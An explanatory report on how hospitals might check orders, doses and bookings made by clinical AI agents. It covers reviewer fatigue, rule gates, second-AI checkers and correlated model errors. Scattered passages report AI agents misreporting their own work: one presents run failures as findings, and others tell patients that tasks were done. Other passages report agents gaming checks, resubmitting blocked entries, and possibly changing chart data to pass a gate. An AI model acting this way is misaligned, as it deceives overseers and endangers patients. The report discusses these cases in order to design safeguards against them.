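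A clinician who reviews a list of proposed orders can judge each one correctly and still not notice that an urgent scan is missing. Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on 100 real requests for specialist advice and on altered versions of those cases. They found that more than 80 percent of the potentially severe errors were failures to recommend something.

A doctor and an AI may also miss the same errors, as two nurses can. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) is mainly about this risk, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough test of it. In that study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its cited sources. They made 736 decisions. The table below is calculated from the published counts.

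| | AI was right (644 decisions) | AI was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right after seeing it | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The top row shows that the errors overlapped, since the physicians did worse on the questions the AI got wrong even before they saw its answers. The bottom row shows the effect of priming. When the AI was wrong, the physicians were less likely to be right after seeing its answer than before, and about two-thirds of its errors ended in a wrong final decision.

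Doctors' overall accuracy still rose with the AI's help, from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. So an AI can make doctors more accurate on average while making them worse at catching its mistakes. A hospital that measures only average accuracy would not detect the second effect.

Citations made the physicians more confident in both directions. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and this difference may arise because wrong answers that look well supported come from harder questions. Still, showing the reviewer supporting passages, as in the proposal for cancer drugs, could make a wrong order more persuasive.

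### Four hundred orders a day

Suppose an AI writes 400 orders a day and one clinician approves them all. At 30 seconds each:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

Reviewing the orders at 30 seconds each would take a clinician nearly half a working day, with barely enough time to read each order and a summary. If she spent two minutes on each order so that she could open the chart, the work would take more than 13 hours.

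Hospital pharmacists already work at about this pace on orders written by people. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, studied 13,404 orders for ten common drugs at the Mayo Clinic. The median review took 10 seconds, and 98 percent of the orders passed. Many were for simple drugs such as paracetamol and laxatives, so a quick look may often have been enough.

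It is less clear how much a heavy workload harms accuracy. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* covers nearly 1.9 million orders at one institution and reports that errors increased with the number of orders each pharmacist verified. But it includes only 92 errors, all reported voluntarily. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* gives the error rates per shift, but a pharmacist who verifies twice as many orders will make more errors per shift even if she is equally careful with each one.

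Programming provides clearer evidence. Anthropic's AI programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", the counterpart of alert fatigue in hospitals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests.

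A high approval rate could just mean that most commands were safe, so Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A doctor who could lose her licence may be more careful with a patient than a tester is with someone else's files. But a reviewer working steadily at 30 seconds an order would reach her fiftieth in under 25 minutes.

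Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed and 3 percent of its individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of the plans because they wanted something different, not because they found an error. Even so, people seem to engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones.

Hospital records may not show that a reviewer was tired, just as they may not show that a time-out was done by rote. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* reports that 73 pharmacists in one dispensing system overrode 93,010 alerts in three months and gave "Clinician Reviewed" as the reason for 89.4 percent of them.

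### What does a run of clean reviews prove?

One plan is to review every order at first and relax the review if nothing goes wrong, as Utah's agreement with Doctronic does after its first 250 patients and again after another 1,000. How much a clean run proves depends on its length. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time is the solution to:

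(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. If they find none in 1,000, it could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 300 serious errors in 100,000 orders. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error.

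The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only a fraction d, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). Doctors who catch a third of the errors, as in the experiment with patient messages, could find no serious errors in 250 cases even if the true rate were as high as 3.6 percent, or in 1,000 cases even if it were as high as 0.9 percent.

It also assumes that later cases will resemble the earlier ones. If 250 cases are spread over 190 drugs, most drugs will have come up only once or twice. A new version of the AI may make different mistakes, so strictly speaking, the count should restart.

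A worse problem with agreement rates is that careless reviewers raise them. If an AI gets 2 orders in 100 wrong, a reviewer who catches both and accepts the rest agrees with it 98 percent of the time, while one who approves everything without reading agrees 100 percent of the time. A programme that requires more than 98 percent agreement would pass only the careless reviewer.

The reviewer and the AI can also agree because they share the same wrong information, like two nurses who calculate a dose from the same wrong weight. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an AI on the records of 277 British patients. The AI flagged all 206 patients in whom the reviewing clinician found a significant problem, but the clinician could see the AI's output while judging each case, which probably inflated the agreement. It is not known what a clinician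 would have found without that output. The clinician still judged the AI's account of the problems only partly correct in 85 of the 206 patients.

### Review only the risky orders

The simplest way to reduce the load is to send the clinician fewer orders. If only 40 of the 400 need review, she can spend five minutes on each in the same 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is long enough to open the chart.

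Choosing the 40 is difficult. At the Mayo Clinic, Ojha and colleagues ran a set of rules in the background without showing pharmacists the results. The rules would have cleared 7,493 orders, more than half of the total, and pharmacists had passed all but 105 of these. Those 105 were 39 percent of the orders that did not pass pharmacist review, but the researchers found no significant safety concern among them. Nearly half involved changes to the schedule, and 19 were duplicates that the rules had also caught.

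That is encouraging for simple drugs and rules written by pharmacists. It is weaker support for letting an AI refer cases when it is unsure, because an AI can be confident and wrong. *When Silence Signals Safety* raises the further objection that staff may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that an order is correct. A pharmacist who would once have questioned an odd dose might approve it because the software had not flagged it.

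### Decide before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who commits to her own decision before seeing the AI's can't be primed by it. The evidence on whether deciding first helps is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis. Fogliato and colleagues found the reverse with veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed their minds after committing and so gained less from the AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

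Those studies mostly asked which order of working gives the best diagnosis. A final check only has to catch the AI's errors, and stubborn reviewers might be better at that. But reviewers who decide first don't always keep their answers. Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer before they saw the AI, and the physicians still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. A hospital could avoid this by sending every disagreement to someone else instead of letting the first clinician revise her answer.

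Software can also alert clinicians only when its result differs from their decision. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 pharmacists checking pills, although they measured trust, not accuracy. Trust fell most when the software wrongly flagged a correct decision, so frequent false alerts could lead pharmacists to ignore it.

The greatest drawback of having a clinician work out each order from the chart is time, because she does the work the AI was supposed to save her. That may be worthwhile for chemotherapy, but it would defeat the purpose of automating routine renewals.

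### Audit afterwards

An audit after the act can be slower and more thorough, since no patient is waiting, and the auditor can work from the full chart without seeing what the AI decided. It is therefore a better way to measure the error rate than a hurried approval. But it can't serve as a final check, because the order has already taken effect. An audit is much better suited to a 90-day renewal of a stable drug, where there may be time to phone the patient about an error, than to an injection.

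Audits are also slow to find rare errors. A hospital that audits 5 percent of 400 daily orders examines 20 a day. By the rule of three, it would have to audit 3,000 orders and find no serious errors to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, which would take 150 days. The AI would write 60,000 orders in that time, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 60 of them would contain a serious error.

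## Can software or a second AI make the final check?

Software can make part of the final check on an AI's order. It is probably more dependable than a person at checking fixed rules, such as dose limits. A second AI can catch some errors that no rule covers, but it also raises false alarms and may repeat the first AI's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from past prescriptions, invented cases and exam questions, so applying it to live orders from a clinical AI agent is an inference.

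### Which human failures carry over?

Software can avoid the inattention that is the most likely cause of rote time-outs. A program makes the same comparison for the 400th order of the day as for the first, even if the previous 399 were fine. Pressure to start the operation doesn't affect it, and it can block a senior surgeon's order as easily as a student's. Software checks can also be fast. *EchoMERIT* (2026) describes an AI agent that interprets heart ultrasounds, and its rule checks run in under a millisecond.

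Software and AI checks can repeat other failures of human checks and barcode scanning. If a child's chart lists the wrong weight, software will approve a dose based on that weight, just as the scanner approved 38½ tablets of Septra. Two AI models can miss the same error, as two nurses can misread the same handwriting. And AI agents rewarded for completing tasks sometimes satisfy a check without meeting its purpose, as nurses did when they scanned a wristband barcode on a doorjamb instead of on the patient.

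### How a rule gate works

A rule gate is a program that sits between the agent and the hospital's ordering system and releases an order only if it passes fixed rules. An agent might, for example, try to renew metformin, a diabetes drug, at 1,000 mg twice a day for a woman whose kidney function has recently become much worse.

The agent first submits the order as separate fields for the patient, drug, dose and frequency, so the gate doesn't have to interpret any prose. Hospitals already have a suitable format in FHIR, a data standard that the major commercial record systems support. Medical agents in the test environment *PhysicianBench* (2026) use it to read charts and create drug orders and appointments.

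The gate then reads the live chart instead of the agent's summary, because agents misread charts. The best agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) answered 77 percent of questions about patient records correctly. Stronger models probably do better, but they can still mistake a fault in their own work for a fact. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent whose search for allergies failed might likewise conclude that the patient has none.

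Next, the gate compares the order with the chart:

| Rule | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The order is for the patient who made the request | Name and date of birth match | Pass |
| The agent may renew this drug | Metformin is on the list | Pass |
| The daily dose is within the limit | 2,000 mg is within the limit | Pass |
| The patient has no recorded allergy to it | None recorded | Pass |
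| Kidney function is at least 30 on a standard scale | Last week's test gave 26 | Refuse |

The gate blocks the order, records the reason and refers the patient to a clinician. If the agent had relied on a kidney test from last year, its own summary might have looked reasonable.

The hospital also has to decide what happens if the gate can't make a comparison, for example because there is no recent kidney test. The system described in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes a cautious approach, sending the prescription to a pharmacist if it can't match a drug to its reference entry. The Shanghai eye hospital's software instead issued prescriptions when a pharmacist failed to answer within 30 seconds.

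A final check works only if the agent can't bypass it. If the agent has its own login to the ordering system, the check is only advisory, because the agent can place the order anyway.

A gate can allow another attempt after some refusals. In *EchoMERIT*, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to correct a recoverable error, but the gate always refuses a request outside the system's scope. In a gate for drug orders, a missing unit could be a recoverable error, while a drug that isn't on the list would be out of scope.

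### Are rules better than a model at following a guideline?

An AI model can also read a guideline and apply it, which would save the hospital from turning the guideline into code. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on lung cancer cases, using guidelines that sort patients into nine treatment scenarios.

The model and the rule program received the same facts about each patient, including the stage of the cancer. The program chose the scenario that matched the clinicians' plan in 79.9 percent of cases. The model did so in 59.5 percent at best, and asking it to reason step by step did not help. The gap was wider for patients whose cancer had spread. In those cases, the program matched the plan 86.8 percent of the time and the model 52.1 percent at best.

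But the same rules did badly with poor input. In a test using facts that a model had extracted from the record, the program matched the clinicians' plan in 67.0 percent of cases when the model filled in fixed fields and a separate program calculated the stage. The figure fell to 24.7 percent when the rules relied on the model's free-text summary and stage estimate. This is good evidence that a gate should read coded entries in the chart rather than the agent's account of them.

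The models in these tests were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the leading models would probably narrow the gap. The study also measured agreement with clinicians' plans, which may not always have been right.

### What rules leave out

A rule gate can't catch an error that nobody anticipated. If a specialist stopped a drug last week and recorded this only in a letter, the drug may still be on the patient's medication list, and the renewal will pass every rule in the table. Dinc and Ardic write in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that early rule-based systems worked in narrow areas of medicine but struggled as health data became more complex and varied.

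*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* gives some idea of how many of an AI's failures rules could prevent. It identified 178 failures in the AI's reviews of British patients' drugs, of which only 25 were factual errors. In three cases, for example, the AI was wrong about what was in Monomil XL, a heart drug, and in one of them it implied that the drug was an opioid. A gate could prevent such errors by looking up each drug in an official database.

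In another 23 failures, the AI pursued a sensible goal in an unsafe way. For example, it recommended abruptly stopping amitriptyline for a 76-year-old woman who should have reduced it gradually, and it recommended starting a blood thinner without first calculating the patient's bleeding risk. Rules could catch some of these failures as well.

Even if rules caught all 48, the other 130 of the 178 failures (73 percent) would remain. Most of these came from acting on too little information or applying a guideline without regard to the patient. One frail 80-year-old woman had stopped four kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier. The AI recommended restarting all of them, which was probably the wrong goal given her age and condition. An agent that writes orders may have a different mix of failures from an AI that reviews them, but it would have to make the same kinds of judgement.

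Rules can also block good orders. One patient in the study took 3.75 mg of ramipril a day as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains that dose. The AI flagged the second tablet as a duplicate, and a simple rule against duplicates would have done the same.

### How many errors does a second AI catch?

A second AI can read letters and notes in addition to coded entries, so it could in principle notice that the specialist had stopped the drug. Two studies compared AI with pharmacists at finding prescribing errors. In both, people had written or constructed the prescriptions, so neither study tested an AI checking another AI.

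Liu and colleagues tested a model on 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese hospital, giving it extracts from each drug's package insert. Experienced pharmacists who had not seen the model's results judged 62 inappropriate. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test of 40 constructed cases containing 91 errors. The typical patient had 13 drug orders.

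The false alarm figures below are the share of each checker's flags that were wrong, calculated from the published results.

| Study | Checker | Errors caught (%) | Flags that were false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | AI alone | 100 | 19 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pharmacist alone | 55 | 21 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pharmacist with AI | 98 | 8 |
| Ong and colleagues | AI alone | 51 | 65 |
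| Ong and colleagues | Pharmacist alone | 46 | 48 |
| Ong and colleagues | Pharmacist with AI | 61 | 43 |

The AI's perfect detection rate in the Chinese hospital is less impressive than it looks. Of the 67 errors in those 62 prescriptions, 51 involved drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, which the AI could check against the package insert. None of the 67 was a dangerous drug interaction. The AI also had no information about allergies, kidney function or earlier prescriptions, so the study didn't test how well it would use them. The two pharmacists it outperformed had only one or two years of experience.

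The study does show the value of a good reference. The model made a false statement for 19.7 percent of the prescriptions without the package inserts and 4.7 percent with them. Most of the remaining mistakes were about drug interactions.

Ong and colleagues' results probably understate what AI can do now, because the model they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date. Their study had only six pharmacists, and the overall differences between pharmacists alone, the AI alone and pharmacists with the AI were not statistically significant. The AI alone caught 52 percent of the errors that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists with the AI caught 66 percent. But pharmacists did worse on dosing errors with the AI's help, catching 43 percent of them, compared with 52 percent without it.

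The pharmacists in the Chinese study helped mainly by dismissing false alarms. They dismissed 10 of the AI's 15 false alarms and accepted the other five, but they also dismissed one alarm about a real error. If the AI had acted alone, the hospital would have caught that error but held up 1 in 10 of the correct prescriptions.

### False alarms when errors are rare

In the Chinese sample, 29 percent of prescriptions had a problem, so most of the AI's flags were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5 percent had a problem, about 35 percent of the flags would be correct.

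An agent ready for unsupervised use should make far fewer errors than that. Suppose it writes 400 orders a day, 1 in 1,000 of them is wrong, and the second AI performs as well as it did in the Chinese hospital. The second AI would flag about 40 correct orders a day and one wrong order every two and a half days, so about 1 flag in 100 would catch a real error.

A clinician would have time to review 40 orders a day properly, but she would release 99 of every 100. The person who handles the second AI's alarms might still get bored when errors are rare, even though the AI doesn't.

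### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A second AI, like a second nurse, adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a related kind of overlap by comparing 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, rather than the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where the questions usually had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

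Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, and company and design didn't fully explain this. So buying the second AI from another company should help, but it won't make the two AIs' errors independent, and the overlap may grow as models improve.

The effect on a final check depends on how the second AI works. Suppose it reads the chart and writes its own order, and a program compares the two. A wrong order then gets through only if both AIs make the same mistake:

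P(wrong order gets through) = P(second AI is also wrong) × P(it makes the same mistake)

If the first AI writes 1,000 wrong orders and the second AI is also wrong in 500 of those cases, the two will agree on 300 wrong orders at the 60 percent rate. They will disagree in the other 200 cases, so the program will still stop those orders. If the second AI chose among the wrong answers at random, the two would agree on about 167 wrong orders. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A drug order can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a four-option question, and none of these studies measured how often two AIs write the same wrong order.

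It takes less work to show the second AI the finished order and ask whether it is correct. This resembles a primed double check and may have the same weakness, though that is an inference.

Kim and colleagues also tested AI models as graders that compared other models' answers with their own. Each grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. If a hospital used a cheap, weak model to check a stronger agent, the checker could therefore hold up many good orders.

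Models may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased. This bias is different from overlooking an overdose, but it is a good reason not to let a model approve its own orders.

Giving the second AI different information may help more than choosing a different model. If the agent works from the drug list and the second AI also reads the specialist's letters, the second AI could find that the specialist had stopped the drug, even if both are copies of the same model. Two unrelated models that read only the drug list would probably both approve the renewal.

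### What if the agent keeps trying?

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but an AI model may not. The British researchers ran their AI ten times on the same patients' records. When it had flagged a patient in the first review, it flagged that patient again 96.4 percent of the time. When it had found nothing in the first review, it raised a problem in 37.1 percent of later runs.

This is a weakness if an agent can resubmit an order that the second AI has refused. With a 3.6 percent chance of approval on each attempt, and assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

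1 − 0.964¹⁰ = 0.31

The true figure would probably be lower, because a few borderline patients may account for most of the changes. A hospital should still count refusals and send the order to a person after the first or second one.

An agent can't get past a fixed rule by submitting the same order again, but it may be able to change the data the rule checks. Suppose the gate blocks daily methotrexate unless the patient's chart lists a suitable cancer diagnosis. If the agent can add diagnoses, it can supply the missing one. The gate should therefore accept only a diagnosis that a clinician entered.

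Training can create a similar problem. *EchoMERIT* records every time the gate intervenes and later uses those records as part of the reward when training the agent. This could teach the agent to make fewer errors, but it could also teach the agent to make errors that the gate doesn't detect. The gate's records would look equally good in both cases.

### Using both

A hospital could run the rule-based check first, then have a second AI read the notes for problems the rules don't cover. The second AI should be able to hold an order but not release one that the rules have blocked. Otherwise, a persuasive but wrong explanation could get an order past a dose limit. If the second AI missed an error, the patient would be no worse off than with the rules alone, provided staff did not relax their own checks because the AI was there.

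This arrangement follows from the strengths and weaknesses of each checker, but none of these studies tested it. It also leaves the hospital with orders that are neither clearly safe nor clearly wrong. Dinc and Ardic want explicit clinical approval for high-impact decisions. Such approval is easier to justify for a few difficult orders than for all 400, but someone must be available to decide quickly, because delaying a correct order can also harm a patient.

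## What should be checked before an AI orders, doses or schedules care?

Before an AI agent acts, software should compare the intended act with a record the agent did not write, such as a laboratory result or the clinic's calendar, and block the act if the two conflict. The software should then alert someone who can resolve the conflict before the patient is harmed. How strict the check should be depends on whether staff can undo a mistake and how soon they would notice it. Researchers have tested many parts of the three designs below, in medicine or with AI, but nobody has tested any of the designs as a whole.

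### What checks did for six AI agents

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested a safeguard that used fixed rules followed by a second AI. Six AI agents wrote entries in a simulated radiology record, such as whether a patient had received a recommended follow-up scan. In 43 of the 91 cases, an outside document contained a plausible mistake, for example a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

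With only basic access controls, the agents made a severe error in 19.4 percent of attempts. With rules, the rate was 16.7 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. With rules and a second AI, it was 13.2 percent, so the two checks together prevented about a third of the severe errors.

The checks did not prevent more errors because most of the errors looked well supported. In the cases with a misleading document, 58 percent of the severe false statements cited that document as their source. A rule can confirm that a letter exists and belongs to the right patient, but not that the letter is correct. The researchers also tried a larger model as the second AI with two of the agents, but it did not reduce errors further.

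In 41 of the 170 attempts in which the software rightly blocked something, a severe error still remained, for example because the agent deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. The software should therefore check the whole entry again after a refusal.

### Renewing levothyroxine when the last test is old

Suppose a woman asks an AI to renew her levothyroxine for 90 days, and her last thyroid test was 20 months ago. The bottle, the dispensing record and her answers all support the renewal, but the dose may no longer be right. *Prevalence and factors associated with chronic use of levothyroxine* reports that 27 percent of long-term users had thyroid levels outside the target range. Most of those users, 16.6 percent of all long-term users, were taking too much, which raises the risk of fractures and an irregular heartbeat.

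A blood test for TSH, the hormone that regulates the thyroid, would show this. British guidance on GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, suggests testing every three months until two similar results, three months apart, are within range, then once a year.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the AI asks patients whether they have had their monitoring tests. Patients may misremember, and the office lists thyroid tests among the information that dispensing records do not reliably contain. The office proposed requiring recent blood tests for several other drugs, but not for levothyroxine. Asking patients how they feel cannot replace a thyroid test because, according to NICE, which issues the British guidance, symptoms can lag behind a change in treatment by weeks or months.

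A fixed rule can do this comparison. It reads the latest TSH result and its date from the laboratory system, and allows the 90-day renewal if the result is in range and less than 12 months old, or less than three months old for a patient whose levels have not yet settled. Otherwise, it releases only 30 days of tablets and orders a test. Emergency refills from Utah pharmacists can already cover 30 days, so this risk is not unusual.

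The refusal goes to a nurse or pharmacist at the clinic, who contacts the patient within two working days. If the new result is in range, the software releases the other 60 days of tablets; otherwise, a doctor adjusts the dose. In the first 30 days, running out of tablets is probably more dangerous than taking a slightly wrong dose, because a slightly wrong dose does most of its harm over months and the clinic can correct a mistaken renewal with a phone call.

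This rule would raise few pointless alarms. If patients with old tests resemble the long-term users in that study, about one test in four would show a level outside the range, whereas only 1 alert in 56 was real in the earlier example of a warning about rare errors.

But a recent, normal test does not show that the patient needs the drug. *Effects of discontinuation of levothyroxine treatment in older adults* cites a US study in which 65.7 percent of people starting levothyroxine had only a mild form of thyroid disease, and trials in which the drug did not improve symptoms in older patients with that form. The rule would renew their prescriptions every time. A doctor has to ask at a visit whether the patient needs the drug, and Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in.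 The required blood test at least gives patients one reason to come in.

### Changing an insulin or heparin dose after a new result

A hospital patient is on an insulin drip at 4 units an hour. A high glucose reading of 290 mg/dL arrives, and the agent proposes 6 units an hour. This order could be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. The reading could belong to another patient. It could date from before the last increase, in which case the agent would be reacting twice to the same high glucose. A nurse may have changed the rate on the pump by hand, or the blood may have come from an arm that was receiving a sugar solution.

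The agent's summary might not show any of this. The laboratory system or glucose meter records the patient's identity and the time of the sample, and the pump shows the actual rate. A repeat finger-prick test can show whether the reading was accurate.

Software should check identity, times and dose limits, because these checks are exact comparisons. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes software checks of this kind for an insulin pump. The AI model has no direct access to the pump. Fixed software limits the total insulin active in the body and cancels any extra dose if glucose is already near 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute.

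That layer cuts an excessive dose down to the limit, which makes sense for a pump that gets a new reading every few minutes. On a ward, where the next reading may be an hour away, refusing the dose is safer. If the agent orders 60 units an hour because of a misplaced decimal point, cutting it to a maximum of 10 hides the mistake and still gives the patient too much.

The nurse then checks whether the reading fits the patient in front of her, which software can't do. She types in the rate shown on the pump's screen before she sees the agent's proposal. This takes seconds and would reveal a change someone had made by hand.

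Duplicate orders need their own rule. Sometimes an order goes through but the confirmation is lost, so the agent sees the same error message as if the order had failed. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, created this situation 60 times in a simulated health record. When software simply repeated the request, one model produced 51 duplicate entries. With a safeguard that compared the record before and after the attempt, the same model produced none. But the safeguard assumes new orders appear in the record immediately. When the researchers delayed the update, all four models tested failed every one of 60 attempts. So if it is unclear whether an insulin order went through, a nurse should check the pump.

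Heparin needs the same checks, and the software should also block any dose change based on a blood sample taken too soon after the last change, because the drug's effect on clotting takes hours to settle.

Any refusal should go to the bedside nurse at once, and to the prescriber if nobody has resolved it within ten minutes. Meanwhile, the drip continues at its old rate unless the nurse stops it under the ward's usual rules for low glucose or bleeding. Staff can treat an overdose but can't remove the drug once it's given. Still, no default is completely safe, since too little insulin or heparin can also be dangerous.

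### Moving a cancer follow-up appointment

A man has had surgery for bowel cancer, and his surgeon wants a scan by 15 March. He has an appointment on 10 March but will be away, so he phones to move it. The agent offers 2 June and he accepts. The booking matches his request and the calendar.

If someone notices that day, one phone call fixes the problem. If nobody notices until he arrives in June, the scan is 11 weeks late, and if the cancer has returned, it has had that much longer to grow. The hospital can change the booking at any time until then, but it can't recover the lost weeks. The check therefore has to cover the whole period from booking to scan.

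When the agent books an appointment, a rule compares the new date with the latest acceptable date in the surgeon's order. If the new date is later, the rule blocks the booking and the cancer clinic gets the request the same day. If the order says only "repeat scan in three months", an AI model can suggest the latest acceptable date, but someone at the clinic should confirm it once, when the surgeon places the order. The agent must also book the new appointment before it cancels the old one, and the software then checks the calendar to confirm that the new one exists.

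That last step is justified because *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that the weakest AI models often told simulated patients they had done things they had not. The best models failed on accuracy in only 2 to 3 percent of conversations, but they were worse at triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. Agents often handled an administrative request without asking about symptoms, and even the best model met the triage standard in only 88 percent of conversations. The agent should therefore ask every cancer patient a fixed question about new symptoms, and any "yes" should go to a nurse the same day.

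After the booking, the hospital needs a weekly list of patients whose scan is overdue. Software should build the list from the surgeons' orders and the scan reports, without using anything the agent wrote. Only a report of the scan should take a patient off the list. Eminovic and colleagues found that 55 percent of severe errors arose when the agent declared its task complete. One of the mistakes they tested for was recording a scan as done when there was only a confirmed appointment. They note that staff may never recheck an entry that appears complete.

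The weekly list comes after the act, so it isn't a final check, but in this case it probably matters more than a final check would. It would also catch a patient who forgot to come, or a booking that went wrong in a way nobody had foreseen.

### Which of these choices has anyone tested?

"Tested" here means that researchers tested the choice somewhere, usually on a different task.

| Choice | Finding behind it | Status |
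|---|---|---|
| Read the source record, not the agent's summary | Removing this step from the safeguard of Zhan and colleagues cut success by 7 to 16 percentage points in three models | Tested with AI |
| Let a rule compare dates and limits | In Lu and colleagues' study, a rule program followed cancer guidelines better than small AI models did | Tested with AI |
| Add a second AI for problems the rules don't cover | It cut severe errors by a further 3.5 points in the test by Eminovic and colleagues | Tested with AI |
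| Block the order instead of warning | Strom's nearly hard stop changed about four times as many orders as usual practice | Tested in medicine |
| Limit the size of automatic insulin doses | A pump with such limits improved glucose control in a six-month randomised trial | Tested in medicine |
| Have the nurse type in the current rate | Typing in a patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than a click in Adelman and colleagues' trial | Tested in medicine |
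| Give 30 days of tablets during a block | Four patients had to wait for a drug in Strom's trial | Inferred |
| Ask a fixed question about symptoms | The best model failed the triage standard in 12 percent of conversations with Vatanparvar and colleagues' simulated patients | Inferred |
| Keep an overdue list the agent can't edit | Most severe errors in the radiology test arose when agents declared a task complete | Inferred |
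| Deadlines of ten minutes, one day and two working days | In Shanghai, software issued prescriptions when pharmacists did not answer within 30 seconds | Inferred |

The deadlines have the weakest support. The Shanghai case suggests that a refusal should not become an approval when time runs out, but it does not show how long a patient can safely wait.

### Missing data, emergencies and downtime

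A hospital should decide in advance what happens when the check can't make its comparison or a patient can't wait for it. Otherwise, staff will find their own ways around the check, as nurses did with copied wristbands.

If a result is missing, the software should treat it as unknown, not as normal, and refer the case to a person. But refusing everything unknown can block actions unnecessarily. In the radiology test, one rule rejected any claim about a task's status that the other rules did not cover. When rules were the only check, that rule caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks. The agents could usually revise their entries and carry on, but a patient with no blood test on file can't fix the problem in seconds. The levothyroxine design therefore pairs the refusal with a short-term supply of the drug.

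In an emergency, a doctor or nurse should be able to override the checks and give a drug immediately. Only staff should be able to use the override, because an AI agent could use it to complete an order the software had blocked. The override should release only what the emergency requires, such as a single dose, and the person using it should pick a reason from a short list. A pharmacist should review each use the next working day. At Vanderbilt, the nurse who gave the wrong drug said overrides had become part of daily practice. If staff start using the override for ordinary orders, the hospital should look for the delay that is causing this.

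When the record system is down, the agent can't read its sources and should stop acting. Staff then order and record drugs on paper, as hospitals already do during outages. Restarting is also risky because doses recorded on paper may not be in the system yet, and an agent that resumes too early could order them again. The agent should only make suggestions until staff have entered the paper records. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed system for supervising clinical AI agents, can similarly reduce what an agent may do on its own, and does so automatically.

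### How can a hospital tell whether the check works?

If the check refuses few orders, the agent may be careful or the check may be useless. To find out which, the hospital can plant errors in a test copy of the record, where they can't affect a patient's care. It could backdate a thyroid test by two years, attach a glucose reading to the wrong patient, or move a scan past its deadline.

If the check catches all 60 of 60 seeded errors, the rule of three says its miss rate for such errors could still be about 5 percent. The hospital would need about 300 catches in a row to lower that upper limit to 1 percent. If the 60 errors were ten each of six kinds, the miss rate for any one kind could be up to 26 percent, using the full formula behind the rule.

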